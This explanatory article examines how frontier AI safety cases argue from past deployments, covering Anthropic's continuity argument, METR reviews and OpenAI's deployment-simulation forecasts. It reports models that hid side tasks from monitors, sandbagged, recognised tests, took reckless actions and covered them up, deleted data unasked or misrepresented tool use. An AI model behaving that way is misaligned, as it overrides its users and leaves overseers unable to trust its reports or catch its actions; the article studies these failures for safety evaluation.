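# How AI safety cases justify claims about conditions absent from past deployment

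## What a safety case is and what its evidence covers

A safety case is a document that sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. The company that builds or runs the system usually writes it before a major decision, such as whether to start a reactor or release an AI model. A regulator, an auditor or the company's own board then decides whether the argument is convincing. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and military equipment for decades. Since about 2024, developers and governments have taken up the idea for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

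A frontier model is often deployed under conditions that nobody has observed. It may be more capable than any model before it, work with less supervision, or reach people whose habits nobody has studied. The safety case must then include an argument for why evidence gathered under earlier conditions is relevant to the new ones.

### The parts of a safety case

The most widely cited definition comes from the UK Ministry of Defence, whose Defence Standard 00-56 requires an argument that a system is acceptably safe "for a specific application in a specific operating environment". Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a case into four parts, and sketch each of them for an imaginary model:

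- The claim (they say "objective") is that the model's chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year.
- The argument is that the model is too weak to cause such an event even if it tried, because it falls short of a list of dangerous capabilities.
- The evidence includes test results, a consultation with experts on where to draw those capability lines, and a report from outside red-teamers, people whose job is to attack the system.
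- The context (they say "scope") is access for anyone with a free online account, with an AI monitor that flags suspected misuse to staff. It also has an expiry condition. The case allows for a year of expected improvement in the software and prompts that people build around the model, and for a limited amount of further training. Past those margins the developer has to write a new case.

The burden of proof lies with the developer. Buhl and colleagues assume the system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise. A list of good practices followed cannot replace that argument, because a developer can follow them all and still release a dangerous system.

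Britain's nuclear industry was the first to adopt safety cases, in 1965, eight years after the fire at the Windscale reactor. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe this as part of a move away from detailed rules, in which the regulator set goals and operators had to show how they met them. Other industries followed after disasters, including offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988 and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) also lists aviation, carmaking and medicine. But the review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 highlighted how a safety case can become mere paperwork. Habli and colleagues also concede that industries adopt the method because it looks sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works.

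The logic of safety cases is older than the diagrams now used to present them. In the 1950s the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin described how people argue outside mathematics. In his best-known example, someone concludes that Harry is a British subject because he was born in Bermuda. This step needs a further premise, which Toulmin called the warrant, that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. Engineers first wrote their safety arguments in ordinary prose, but, as *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) explains, it was hard to ensure that everyone involved understood the argument in the same way. Two kinds of diagram replaced this prose in the 1990s. Goal Structuring Notation, from the University of York, is a flow chart that breaks a large goal into smaller ones until each rests on evidence. Claims-Arguments-Evidence breaks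 down claims in much the same way, and puts the argument connecting a claim to its support in a separate box.

A warrant normally goes in that box, though an author can leave it out. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point to a published template for frontier AI in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack is linked directly to the evidence, with no argument in between.

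### A claim that outruns its evidence

Suppose a company has run a chat assistant for a year. A person reads each of its text answers before acting on it, and no serious harm has followed. The company now wants to release a stronger successor as an agent, a model that uses software tools to complete tasks by itself. The safety case for the agent cites the assistant's year without serious harm as evidence that the agent is safe. The source conditions are those in which the company gathered the evidence, and the target conditions are those the safety claim covers.

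| | Source conditions | Target conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The present assistant | A stronger successor |
| Means of acting | Text only | Running code, sending messages, changing files |
| Human check | Someone reads each answer before using it | Nobody looks until the task is over |
| Length of a task | Minutes | Hours or days |
| Users | People who wanted a chat assistant | Firms handing over whole jobs, and anyone with a use for an unsupervised agent |

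Written out as Toulmin would have it, the argument has a hole in the middle:

- Evidence: under the source conditions, the assistant caused no serious harm in a year.
- Warrant: missing.
- Claim: under the target conditions, the successor will cause no serious harm.

One candidate for the missing line is that whatever kept the assistant harmless will keep the successor harmless too. Whether this is true depends on what kept the assistant harmless, and its clean year is compatible with several explanations. The model may have had no tendency to do damage, and that might well be true of the successor too. Or it may have occasionally proposed something damaging that the reader knew to ignore, in which case the safety came from the reader, whom the new product removes. Or the model may have been too weak to do much harm, a protection that shrinks as models improve.

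Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, work through a similar gap in software testing. Their example is a test oracle, the means by which engineers judge whether a test came out right. The engineers have validated it thoroughly, but against the previous version of the system. This looks like strong evidence until a critic asks whether the requirements have changed since then. Where they have, the old validation is worth nothing, unless the engineers know more about how the oracle works. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want to know how well a piece of evidence separates a claim from its negation, and among the measures they discuss is one by Kemeny and Oppenheim:

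$$\frac{p - q}{p + q}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and $q$ the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The measure is zero when the evidence is equally likely either way.

Some invented numbers illustrate this for the chat assistant. The claim is that the successor is safe as an unattended agent, and the evidence is the assistant's harmless year. If the claim is true, a harmless year was very likely, so let $p$ be 99%. If the claim is false, a harmless year was still likely, because the readers would have stopped nearly all harm, so let $q$ be 95%. The measure is then about 0.02. To raise it to 0.8, $q$ would have to fall to about 10%, which means that a model line that would be unsafe as an agent would nearly always have caused visible harm as a chat assistant under review. Another year of chats would hardly help, since the readers would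 stop nearly all harm in those as well.

Bloomfield and Rushby advise authors to make each step of the argument deductive, so that the premises guarantee the conclusion, and to add any premise this requires. An author who cannot yet support an added premise should still include it as a placeholder showing that something is missing. Reviewers can then see the gap and look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a step.

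### Three kinds of absence

The table mixes three changes that need different evidence. One is a new deployment regime, which means using a model in a new way, such as with tools, with more autonomy, or at a larger scale. Britain saw the risks of such a change in the summer of 2026. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the minister for AI, describes incidents in which operators gave an agent a task, usually with rules or details of its environment, and left it to work for hours or days. The agents took consequential actions that nobody had intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's AI Security Institute all reported cases. The risk from larger scale is harder to see. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "black swans" for rare inputs that make a model misbehave catastrophically. An input that occurs once in ten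 million uses will probably not appear in a hundred thousand tests, but a product with a billion uses will receive it about a hundred times.

A new capability level can invalidate the argument even if the product stays the same. In 2024, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reasoned that the models of the time lacked the abilities needed for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so tests showing this were enough. It added that much more capable models might need other kinds of argument. Narayan cites the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks that models can reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, with most of the latest models well above that trend. Even at the five-month rate, a successor released ten months later would handle tasks four times as long.

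A new population of users also brings a distribution shift, a difference between the mix of inputs in testing and the mix in use, because people differ in what they ask for, how skilled they are and whether they mean harm. Clymer and colleagues give the example of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safeguards. A test team may put less effort into finding them than the public does collectively. Safety engineers usually keep such problems small by restricting the claim. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that they assure a system only for a stated set of environmental conditions, its operational design domain, and usually only for intended use. Limits this narrow are hard to set for a general-purpose model that anyone can open an account to use.

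The imaginary company's release involves all three changes at once, and testing them one at a time would not be enough. The company could run the old assistant unattended for a month, then run the successor for a month with a person reading everything, and find nothing wrong in either trial. The successor might still be able to find a flaw in the software that confines it, which would matter most when nobody is reading. Neither trial would have tested a model with that ability while it was unattended. If a user also asked the successor to find such a flaw, the situation would be even further from anything in the evidence.

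### What a case argues, and what carries it across

Clymer and colleagues sort safety arguments into four types, according to the reason given for expecting no catastrophe. An inability argument is that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. To support it, a red team lists the ways the model or its users might do serious harm, then designs simpler proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not do that harm. The team trains the model specifically to pass these tasks and checks that it still fails. A control argument is that the model could not cause a catastrophe under the monitoring and restrictions around it, even if it could without them. A trustworthiness argument is that the model could do great harm but will not, because it reliably behaves as its developer intended. In a deference argument, people rely on AI advisers whose judgement about safety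 is at least as good as that of human experts. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through the types in this order as models grew stronger.

None of the types closes the gap by itself. The inability argument includes a premise that the model will remain incapable throughout the deployment window, the period the case covers, even as it learns or people modify it. The trustworthiness argument has a matching premise about good behaviour. The empty line in the chat assistant's case recurs in both arguments, and developers have three main ways of filling it.

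With an inductive warrant, a developer argues that a system will stay safe because the new situation resembles past ones. The company that cites its harmless year relies on this warrant, whether or not it says so. With a mechanistic warrant, the developer argues from the system's design, training or internal workings to how it will behave anywhere in a stated range of conditions. With a stress-test warrant, the developer tests the system in conditions at least as hard as the target conditions and argues that, because it behaved safely in the tests, it will be safe in the target conditions too.

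Feakins and colleagues observe that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and that tests, such as those for bird strikes, are one step among many. They criticize safety cases for frontier AI because developers tend to look for faults in a finished model and argue that it is safe because they found none.

Each of the four types of argument can use more than one of the three warrants. A developer who argues inability can reason inductively that because capabilities have grown at a known pace, they will stay below the dangerous level for another year, which is roughly how Buhl and colleagues arrive at their safety margin. The same developer could also point to a mechanism, such as training data that left out the relevant biology. The proxy tasks can serve as a stress test, because a model that fails them even after being trained for them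 will presumably also fail for a user who can give it less help.

Inductive evidence for trustworthiness might be that a predecessor model followed its rules. A mechanistic argument might start from an inspection of the model's internals that found no sign of deception, and a stress test might give the model a tempting chance to break a rule unseen. Deferring to an AI adviser also needs justification, because people can check its verdicts on older, weaker models but want its verdict on a model they cannot judge themselves.

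### Who asks for safety cases

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation earlier than release. Developers would need it before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Ideally the documents would amount to safety cases, but OpenAI calls these an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each new level of capability.

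*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. A member of another team looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. Any senior reviewer can veto the run. If a newly discovered problem might invalidate the case, a plan to pause all affected runs takes effect.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. One is the "absence of safety-proof evidence before release", and another is the lack of independent checks on developers' claims. Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, and its AI institute depends on developers' voluntary cooperation.

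AISI noted in 2024 that Google DeepMind's safety framework already included a "safety case with red team validation" and that Anthropic planned "affirmative cases" for more capable models. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of company policies, quotes the later wording, under which such a case should identify the most pressing risks from models that pursue misaligned goals and explain how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. Anthropic's published risk reports contain similar arguments with less formal structure. However, a framework is a policy for all of a company's models. Buhl and colleagues stress that a safety case must show both that the company followed its framework and why doing so keeps the particular model's risk acceptable.

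Some people in the industry would go further and let outside auditors halt a developer whose safety case fails to convince them. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Westover argues that auditors would have no settled principles to judge by and would face heavy pressure to approve, so they would approve dangerous models. In 2024, AISI also thought full safety cases for much more advanced models were impossible for the time being, but it began publishing partial sketches, guessing details where necessary, so that other researchers could look for flaws.

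## Arguing from the record of earlier models

Since October 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published a series of risk reports. In each it argues, as in a safety case, that its models are unlikely to do great harm of their own accord. Such harm would come from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or uses means that its developer did not intend and would reject. For example, a misaligned model working inside an AI company might quietly sabotage safety research or plant weaknesses in the company's code. A new model has little track record, so Anthropic relies partly on the record of earlier models, which it calls a continuity argument.

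### The steps of the argument

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Earlier Claude models came out of much the same training process as the new one, and were not much less capable.
2. If any of them had held dangerous goals, it could not have hidden them through months of heavy use, some of it in high-stakes work.
3. Anthropic, its customers and outside researchers saw no sign of such goals.
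4. The earlier models therefore lacked them, and the training process tends to produce models without them.
5. The new model came out of the same process, so it probably lacks them too.

The argument mainly concerns goals that Anthropic calls coherent, meaning that the model pursues them across many different situations. Anthropic claims less about context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in response to a narrow set of inputs, because ordinary use may never include those inputs.

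In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) relied on the history of the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Customers had used Sonnet 3.7 very widely, and Anthropic's staff had let it write code on the company's research systems. Most of the expected new uses of Opus 4 were larger versions of what people had already tried with earlier models. Researchers inside and outside the company had also spent at least several person-years looking for dangerous goals in Sonnet 3.7, and had seen no viable attempt at sabotage.

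Anthropic also uses the record to defend its tests. Sonnet 3.7 had behaved much the same in testing as it did when staff and customers used it. Before release, testers had generally seen its faults, such as writing code that passed a programming test without solving the problem. The company reasoned that if testing gave a fair picture of Sonnet 3.7, it probably gave a fair picture of Opus 4. Past experience is therefore both evidence about the new model and a reason to expect its test results to carry over to real use.

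Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), which focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, gives the fullest version of the argument. Anthropic warns that it "is not a fully general form of argument" and cannot show in advance that all its future models will be safe. The argument works only if the company has already deployed a model with similar training and not dramatically lower abilities, and has watched that model closely without seeing early warning signs.

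Anthropic made the premise about hiding more explicit over time. In February it said that dangerous goals would probably have shown up because so many people had used the models for so many purposes. In April it added that the earlier models "lack the covert capabilities" to hide such goals reliably. Without that addition the argument has a gap, since heavy use might not expose a model that can hide its goals well.

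### From "very low" to "low"

| Date | Model | Anthropic's rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Anthropic's models generally | Low |

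Anthropic based its ratings for Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 on similar reasoning. It judged that each new model differed from its predecessor only "to a moderate degree", too little for a dramatic change in what the model could do or how it reasoned.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports a "striking leap" in the model's scores on many benchmarks. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic gave the argument from continuity with earlier models less weight than before because the difference in capabilities between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 "is larger than the difference between previous releases". It still thought the argument valid when focusing on the parts of development that matter most for alignment. But when it listed its evidence about the training process in rough order of importance, it put experience with earlier models last, after its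 monitoring of training data and its checks on training tasks.

Anthropic (2026) described the risk as "low" in the summary of the Mythos 5 system card, then corrected this to "very low" on 25 June to match the main text. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, but acknowledged that the evidence could still support "very low". Such incidents weaken an argument that depends on nothing having gone wrong, even if they do not indicate hidden goals.

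The ratings in the table show that Anthropic became more worried, but not by how much. In the pilot report, Anthropic said that it did not understand the possible routes to disaster well enough to agree on a precise probability. The harm being rated also changed, from "catastrophic outcomes" in October and February to "significantly harmful outcomes" in April, which sounds like a wider category.

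### The best-behaved model and the greatest risk

In April Anthropic said that Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model it had released, by a significant margin on nearly every measure, and that it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any of them. Anthropic explains this apparent conflict by comparing the model to a mountain guide. A seasoned guide is more careful than a novice, but his clients may be in more danger overall because they hire him for harder climbs and follow him to more dangerous places.

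A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose staff give an older model 1,000 risky tasks. It misbehaves in 1% of them, and each failure does one unit of damage, for a total of 10 units. Its successor misbehaves in only 0.1% of its tasks, but staff give it 20,000 risky tasks because it is more reliable, and each failure does five units of damage because it is more capable. It fails 20 times and does 100 units of damage, ten times as much as the older model.

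The continuity argument gives reasons to think that the new model will be no more inclined to misbehave than the old one, but not that people will use it in the same way or that its failures will be equally harmful. The risk could therefore rise even if every step of the argument is correct. Anthropic itself says that if it built a much more capable model with the same tendencies as Mythos Preview, it would expect to assign that model a higher risk.

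Good behaviour can lead people to use a model outside the conditions in which it earned its good record. Anthropic's staff found Mythos Preview so dependable that they came to use it broadly, often with more access and less human involvement than earlier models had. Each such step moves the target conditions further from the source conditions and removes some of the people who would have noticed a problem.

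When Mythos Preview met an obstacle, it sometimes took reckless measures to finish the task, and in rare cases early versions seemed to cover this up. By Anthropic's count, dishonesty about such actions, or attempts to make them harder to notice, appeared in less than 0.0002% of completions (individual model outputs). That could still mean up to 2,000 cases in a billion completions.

These incidents also weaken the argument that past experience shows the tests are reliable. The most worrying behaviour in the early pilot stages came to light when staff used the model for complex work, not in Anthropic's evaluation suite. The company admits that it was "not aware of the level of risk that the model posed" when it first deployed the model internally. During training it had seen some loosely similar cheating, but could not tell how that would carry over to real use. What testers saw with Sonnet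 3.7 had matched what users later saw, but the match was poorer for Mythos Preview, which came from the same developer about a year and several models later.

### What METR accepted and disputed

METR, an independent organization that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of these arguments with access to material that Anthropic withheld from the public. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4 was very low. It was less convinced by Anthropic's expectation that serious misalignment would show in the reasoning that models like Opus 4 write out before they answer. METR doubted that this would hold for "instinctual" misaligned reasoning, which a model might act on without writing it out. METR's own confidence drew partly on "experience with previous models", so its review of the inductive argument also relied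 partly on induction.

While answering METR's questions, Anthropic also discovered internal miscommunications about how it had trained its models. The training of Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 had put some pressure on them that probably discouraged them from revealing harmful information in their written reasoning. This affects the record as well as the new model, because a clean set of reasoning transcripts is weaker evidence if training taught the model to keep them clean. Anthropic moved away from the practice, but a technical error later let the software that scored Mythos Preview see its reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. The same error had affected Opus 4.6.

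In March 2026, METR published reviews of two versions of a separate sabotage report on Opus 4.6. The report had its own appendix on continuity with past models. In its review of the first version, METR (2026) agreed with the rating of "very low but not negligible" but found several of the supporting claims weak. METR was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

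A developer cannot have that kind of evidence when it decides whether to release a model. METR could examine the new model's own record, but a safety case written before release can draw only on the records of earlier models. The evidence may never exist if the developer doesn't release the model. Anthropic never made Mythos Preview generally available, and Axios reports that the company has no plans to release an internal model that appears to be even more powerful. If a later continuity argument relies on such a model as the predecessor, the model's record will not include years of public use.

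On the revised version, METR (2026) mainly disagreed with Anthropic about the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment, meaning how likely it would be to detect misalignment if present. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (METR, 2026) covers a different part of the February report, on the danger that AI might speed up research too fast, and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its rating of "very low".

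### What makes two models similar

Anthropic compares models by their training, scale and abilities. In the pilot report, it gave some limits beyond which its conclusions might no longer hold for a later model, such as five times as many episodes of reinforcement learning. Such limits help developers tell when a new model is no longer similar enough to the earlier one. But each limit applies to a single step, and developers take many steps. After four fivefold increases, a model would have 625 times as many episodes as the first, even though each model was within the limit set for the one before.

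A more basic difficulty is that the qualities Anthropic can compare may not determine how a model behaves. Anthropic says that alignment is "very sensitive to the details of finetuning", the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. It therefore planned to repeat at least part of its alignment audit for every newly finetuned model, except after very small adjustments. If small changes in finetuning can alter a model's aims, two models with closely matching size, design and benchmark scores can still have different aims. The continuity argument holds only if alignment is stable under the changes that developers usually make between models. A run of well-behaved models is some evidence of that stability, but only for the kinds of change the developer has already tried.

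The record of earlier models would not be a reliable guide to a new model if someone had deliberately tampered with its training. An attacker who secretly added corrupted data could change the model's behaviour without changing its scale, design or abilities. In its February report, Anthropic says it has defences against most such attacks but cannot rule them out.

Outsiders can check little of this and must take the first premise of the argument largely on trust. In the pilot report, Anthropic withheld its estimate of how much more computing power went into Opus 4 than into Sonnet 3.7. In February it redacted material attached to its claim that Opus 4.6 was close enough to Opus 4.5, and in April it redacted material next to its claim that a valid continuity argument remained for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had commercial reasons for withholding this information, though METR saw unredacted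 versions of some of the reports.

### Whether a clean record means anything if a model can hide

A clean record has at least three possible explanations, which Anthropic sets out in its April report. The model may have no dangerous tendencies, it may have hidden them, or it may have tendencies that neither tests nor ordinary use have brought out.

The hardest case is an unsafe model that hides the fact that it is unsafe. To avoid getting caught, it might do nothing suspicious for many months after release, and its record would then look just like that of a safe model. Anthropic concedes that this is possible but thinks it very unlikely for Opus 4.6 or any weaker model. Hiding so well would take great skill, and the company would expect to have seen less skilful models try and fail first.

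By Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure, a clean record is much weaker evidence that the earlier model was safe if a model with dangerous goals could have hidden them. Let $p$ be the probability of a clean record if the earlier model was safe, and $q$ the probability of one if it had dangerous goals. Suppose that $p$ is 99%. If a model with dangerous goals had a 90% chance of revealing them, then $q$ is 10% and the measure is about 0.82, so the record is strong evidence. If that chance was only 10%, then $q$ is 90% and the measure falls to about 0.05, so the same record is almost no evidence.

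Anthropic's evidence that its models cannot hide what they are doing comes partly from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. When Opus 4 reasoned in writing, it could not avoid mentioning the side task. When Mythos Preview wrote out long reasoning, it completed the side task unnoticed about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. When told to attempt only what it was sure of, Mythos Preview tried a single task and succeeded about 35% of the time, though the same instructions made it less successful on a second, similar test.

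A model could fail these tests on purpose to seem harmless, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic again uses earlier models to argue against this. Scores on the side-task tests rose plausibly from one generation to the next, and the company doubts that Mythos Preview could have faked a result that fitted the trend. But Anthropic was surprised that Opus 4.6 did better than Mythos Preview on two other tests, which measured the ability to keep a password secret and to perform an action at a chosen low rate. After reading transcripts, it concluded that sandbagging was unlikely, though with less confidence than for earlier models.

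This argument is partly circular. The clean record counts as evidence because the models could not hide misbehavior, and the tests that show they could not are credible partly because their results fit the record of earlier models. Other evidence, such as inspections of the models' internal workings, can reduce this circularity, but Anthropic says it had done limited work of this kind on recent models.

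The continuity argument can still hold when a new model is able to hide misalignment, because it requires only that earlier models were unable to. But once that new model becomes part of the record, its good behaviour is only weak evidence about its successor. A developer who cannot reliably measure the ability to hide misalignment will not know when the argument has stopped working.

Anthropic also argues that a model which attacked at all would probably attack more than once, giving monitors several chances to catch it. Suppose a model has $n$ good opportunities to do damage and independently takes each with probability $r$. The probability that it acts exactly once is

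$$n r (1-r)^{n-1}$$

The probability of exactly one attack is highest when $r = 1/n$, and even then it falls towards about 37% as $n$ grows. In the remaining 63% of cases, the model attacks either never or at least twice. This does not establish that an attacker would usually attack again, because in more than half of these cases the model never attacks. When it does attack, it attacks only once about 58% of the time, and this share is larger still when $r$ is smaller. The argument therefore works poorly against a model that rarely attacks, though it works well against one that attacks often.

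A clean record also depends on someone watching for incidents. Anthropic reports that in February 2026, for more than 90% of employees, an AI monitor checked at least a tenth of the changes and commands produced by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The monitor raised about 10,000 flags a week. Software filtered and summarized these, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. Anthropic did not monitor any use of Claude Gov, a version for American national security work. Elsewhere, it expects affected users to report many of the most serious incidents. That seems reasonable for an incident like a deleted database, but less so for research that came out slightly worse than it should have.

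### Sudden changes between generations

The continuity argument also needs models to change gradually. In the pilot report, Anthropic used this premise to dismiss the idea that Opus 4 was only pretending to be unreliable at long tasks. Such pretense would have required Claude models to go quickly from being unreliable to being highly reliable and both able and willing to fake unreliability. The company said its conclusions depended partly on progress being gradual, with no single release bringing a dramatic improvement. Less than six months later, it announced the leap in Mythos Preview's scores.

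Behaviour can also change within a model generation or so. While outsiders were still reviewing the pilot report, Anthropic saw what it called warning signs in two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Both showed evaluation awareness, meaning they recognized when someone was testing them, which may change how a model behaves. Anthropic decided that its report on Opus 4 did not cover either model.

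But a large increase in training or ability does not change every other trait as much. Anthropic greatly expanded reinforcement learning for Opus 4.6 and saw no significant overall rise in reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting a loophole in the task. The model did, however, become somewhat more over-eager when operating a computer through its graphical interface. Mythos Preview improved enormously on benchmarks, only slightly at hiding a side task, and not at all at keeping a password. Its general behaviour got better while its worst failures became more alarming. A developer who knows only that a new model is much more capable therefore cannot tell which other traits have changed, and has to measure each one separately.

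## Forecasting behaviour from replayed conversations and trends

A developer arguing from earlier models can predict a number instead of giving a rating such as "very low". If it predicts that a new model will misreport what its tools did in 200 of every 100,000 replies, it can count the actual cases after release. The argument is still inductive because it assumes that something about the past will carry over to the new model. But the developer has to specify what will carry over, and can check after each release how well that assumption held.

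### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI makes such forecasts with a method it calls Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. Remove identifying details from recent conversations with the current model, and pick user messages from them at random.
2. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest.
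3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
5. Fix the grading instructions, then have another model grade every reply for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that show it is the forecast.
6. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

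The forecast depends on an approximation:

$$r_c(X \to Y) \approx r_c(X)$$

The argument assumes that the new model $X$ shows misbehaviour $c$ about as often when it answers messages that people sent to the old model $Y$ as when people talk to $X$ itself. The sixth step tests this assumption, which is the argument's warrant.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hate speech to falsely claiming to have finished work. They made forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. The forecasts for the first two models were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its predictions on 6 March 2026, before release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April. By then the model was in use, but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes.

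### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would have been 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

The team also checked whether the forecasts got the direction of change right. For comparison, it used OpenAI's existing test of challenging prompts, a set of real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. That test covers only nine kinds of disallowed content, so there were 27 comparisons over three releases.

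| Change in the real rate | Direction right, Deployment Simulation | Direction right, challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.5 or more | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 (57%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |
| All comparisons | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |

OpenAI's headline figure of 92% comes from the first row. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the figure for changes of that size was 84%. Large changes matter most, but a developer cannot know before release which rates will change a lot. The 74% in the last row is therefore a better guide to how far to trust a pre-release forecast of whether a rate will rise or fall.

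The simulation was also compared with a simpler forecast, that each rate would stay where it was under the previous model, which is the crudest form of the continuity argument. For GPT-5.4, the simulation scored better than this forecast on 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average. It did better on 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but on only 3 of the other 9. The simulation also did better on average than the challenging prompts, but the team does not count this result as confirmation because it had corrected an error in that comparison after seeing the outcomes.

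The forecasts for GPT-5.4 also tended to err in the unsafe direction. Five of the 20 were off by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. GPT-5.2 had done this in 11 of every 100,000 replies. The rate was forecast to fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4 but rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

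To find the cause of the errors, the team had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations. Because these messages came from the right population, any remaining error had to come from differences between the simulation and the real product. These differences explained most of the largest errors. Without them, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a mismatch between the sampling pipelines used in simulation and production, which OpenAI has since fixed.

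Calculator hacking was also the only new fault the method found. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated audit detected it when run afterwards on a simulation of that release. OpenAI would therefore have known about it before release if it had been using the method then. This is a single case of a fairly common fault, so it is little evidence of how well the audit finds rarer ones.

According to OpenAI, replaying conversations cannot reliably measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The samples from the three earlier deployments contained about 200,000 conversations each, and a fault that occurs once in 200,000 replies would have a 37% chance of not appearing in that many replies. The limit is higher for unknown kinds of misbehaviour. After GPT-5.4's release, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new, which Williams and colleagues take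 to rule out new kinds of misbehaviour more common than about 1 in 35,000. This assumes that the audit notices anything that occurs at least ten times.

### Whether the model can tell

Real conversations contain few clues that a model is being tested, so evaluation awareness should distort the results less. Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from real use or a test. It classified 5.4% of the real conversations as tests, 5.1% of the simulated ones, and at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations. The clues in the traditional evaluations included exam-style questions and requests for a file called solution.py.

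GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment tests. The rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations.

### Agents and outside auditors

Replay is harder for agents, whose next step depends on files, websites and programs that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems to find out whether it damages them would also be reckless. OpenAI therefore uses a second model to simulate the tools' responses. This simulator has access to the record of the original task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only network services.

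The team tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI's own employees had given to agents. A judge model saw the real ending of a task next to a simulated one and had to pick the real one. The simulated ending fooled the judge 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, which is about what guessing would produce. But the team had tuned the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds, so a judge with a different approach might still tell the endings apart.

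OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a later use of the method. Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each completed the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol.

There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags on tasks where neither model voiced such awareness, but this comparison cannot correct for suspicions that a model did not write down. Second, the monitor judged misbehaviour by reading the models' reasoning, and OpenAI reports elsewhere in the system card that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information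 there. The monitor may therefore have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour, which could explain some of the fall in flags.

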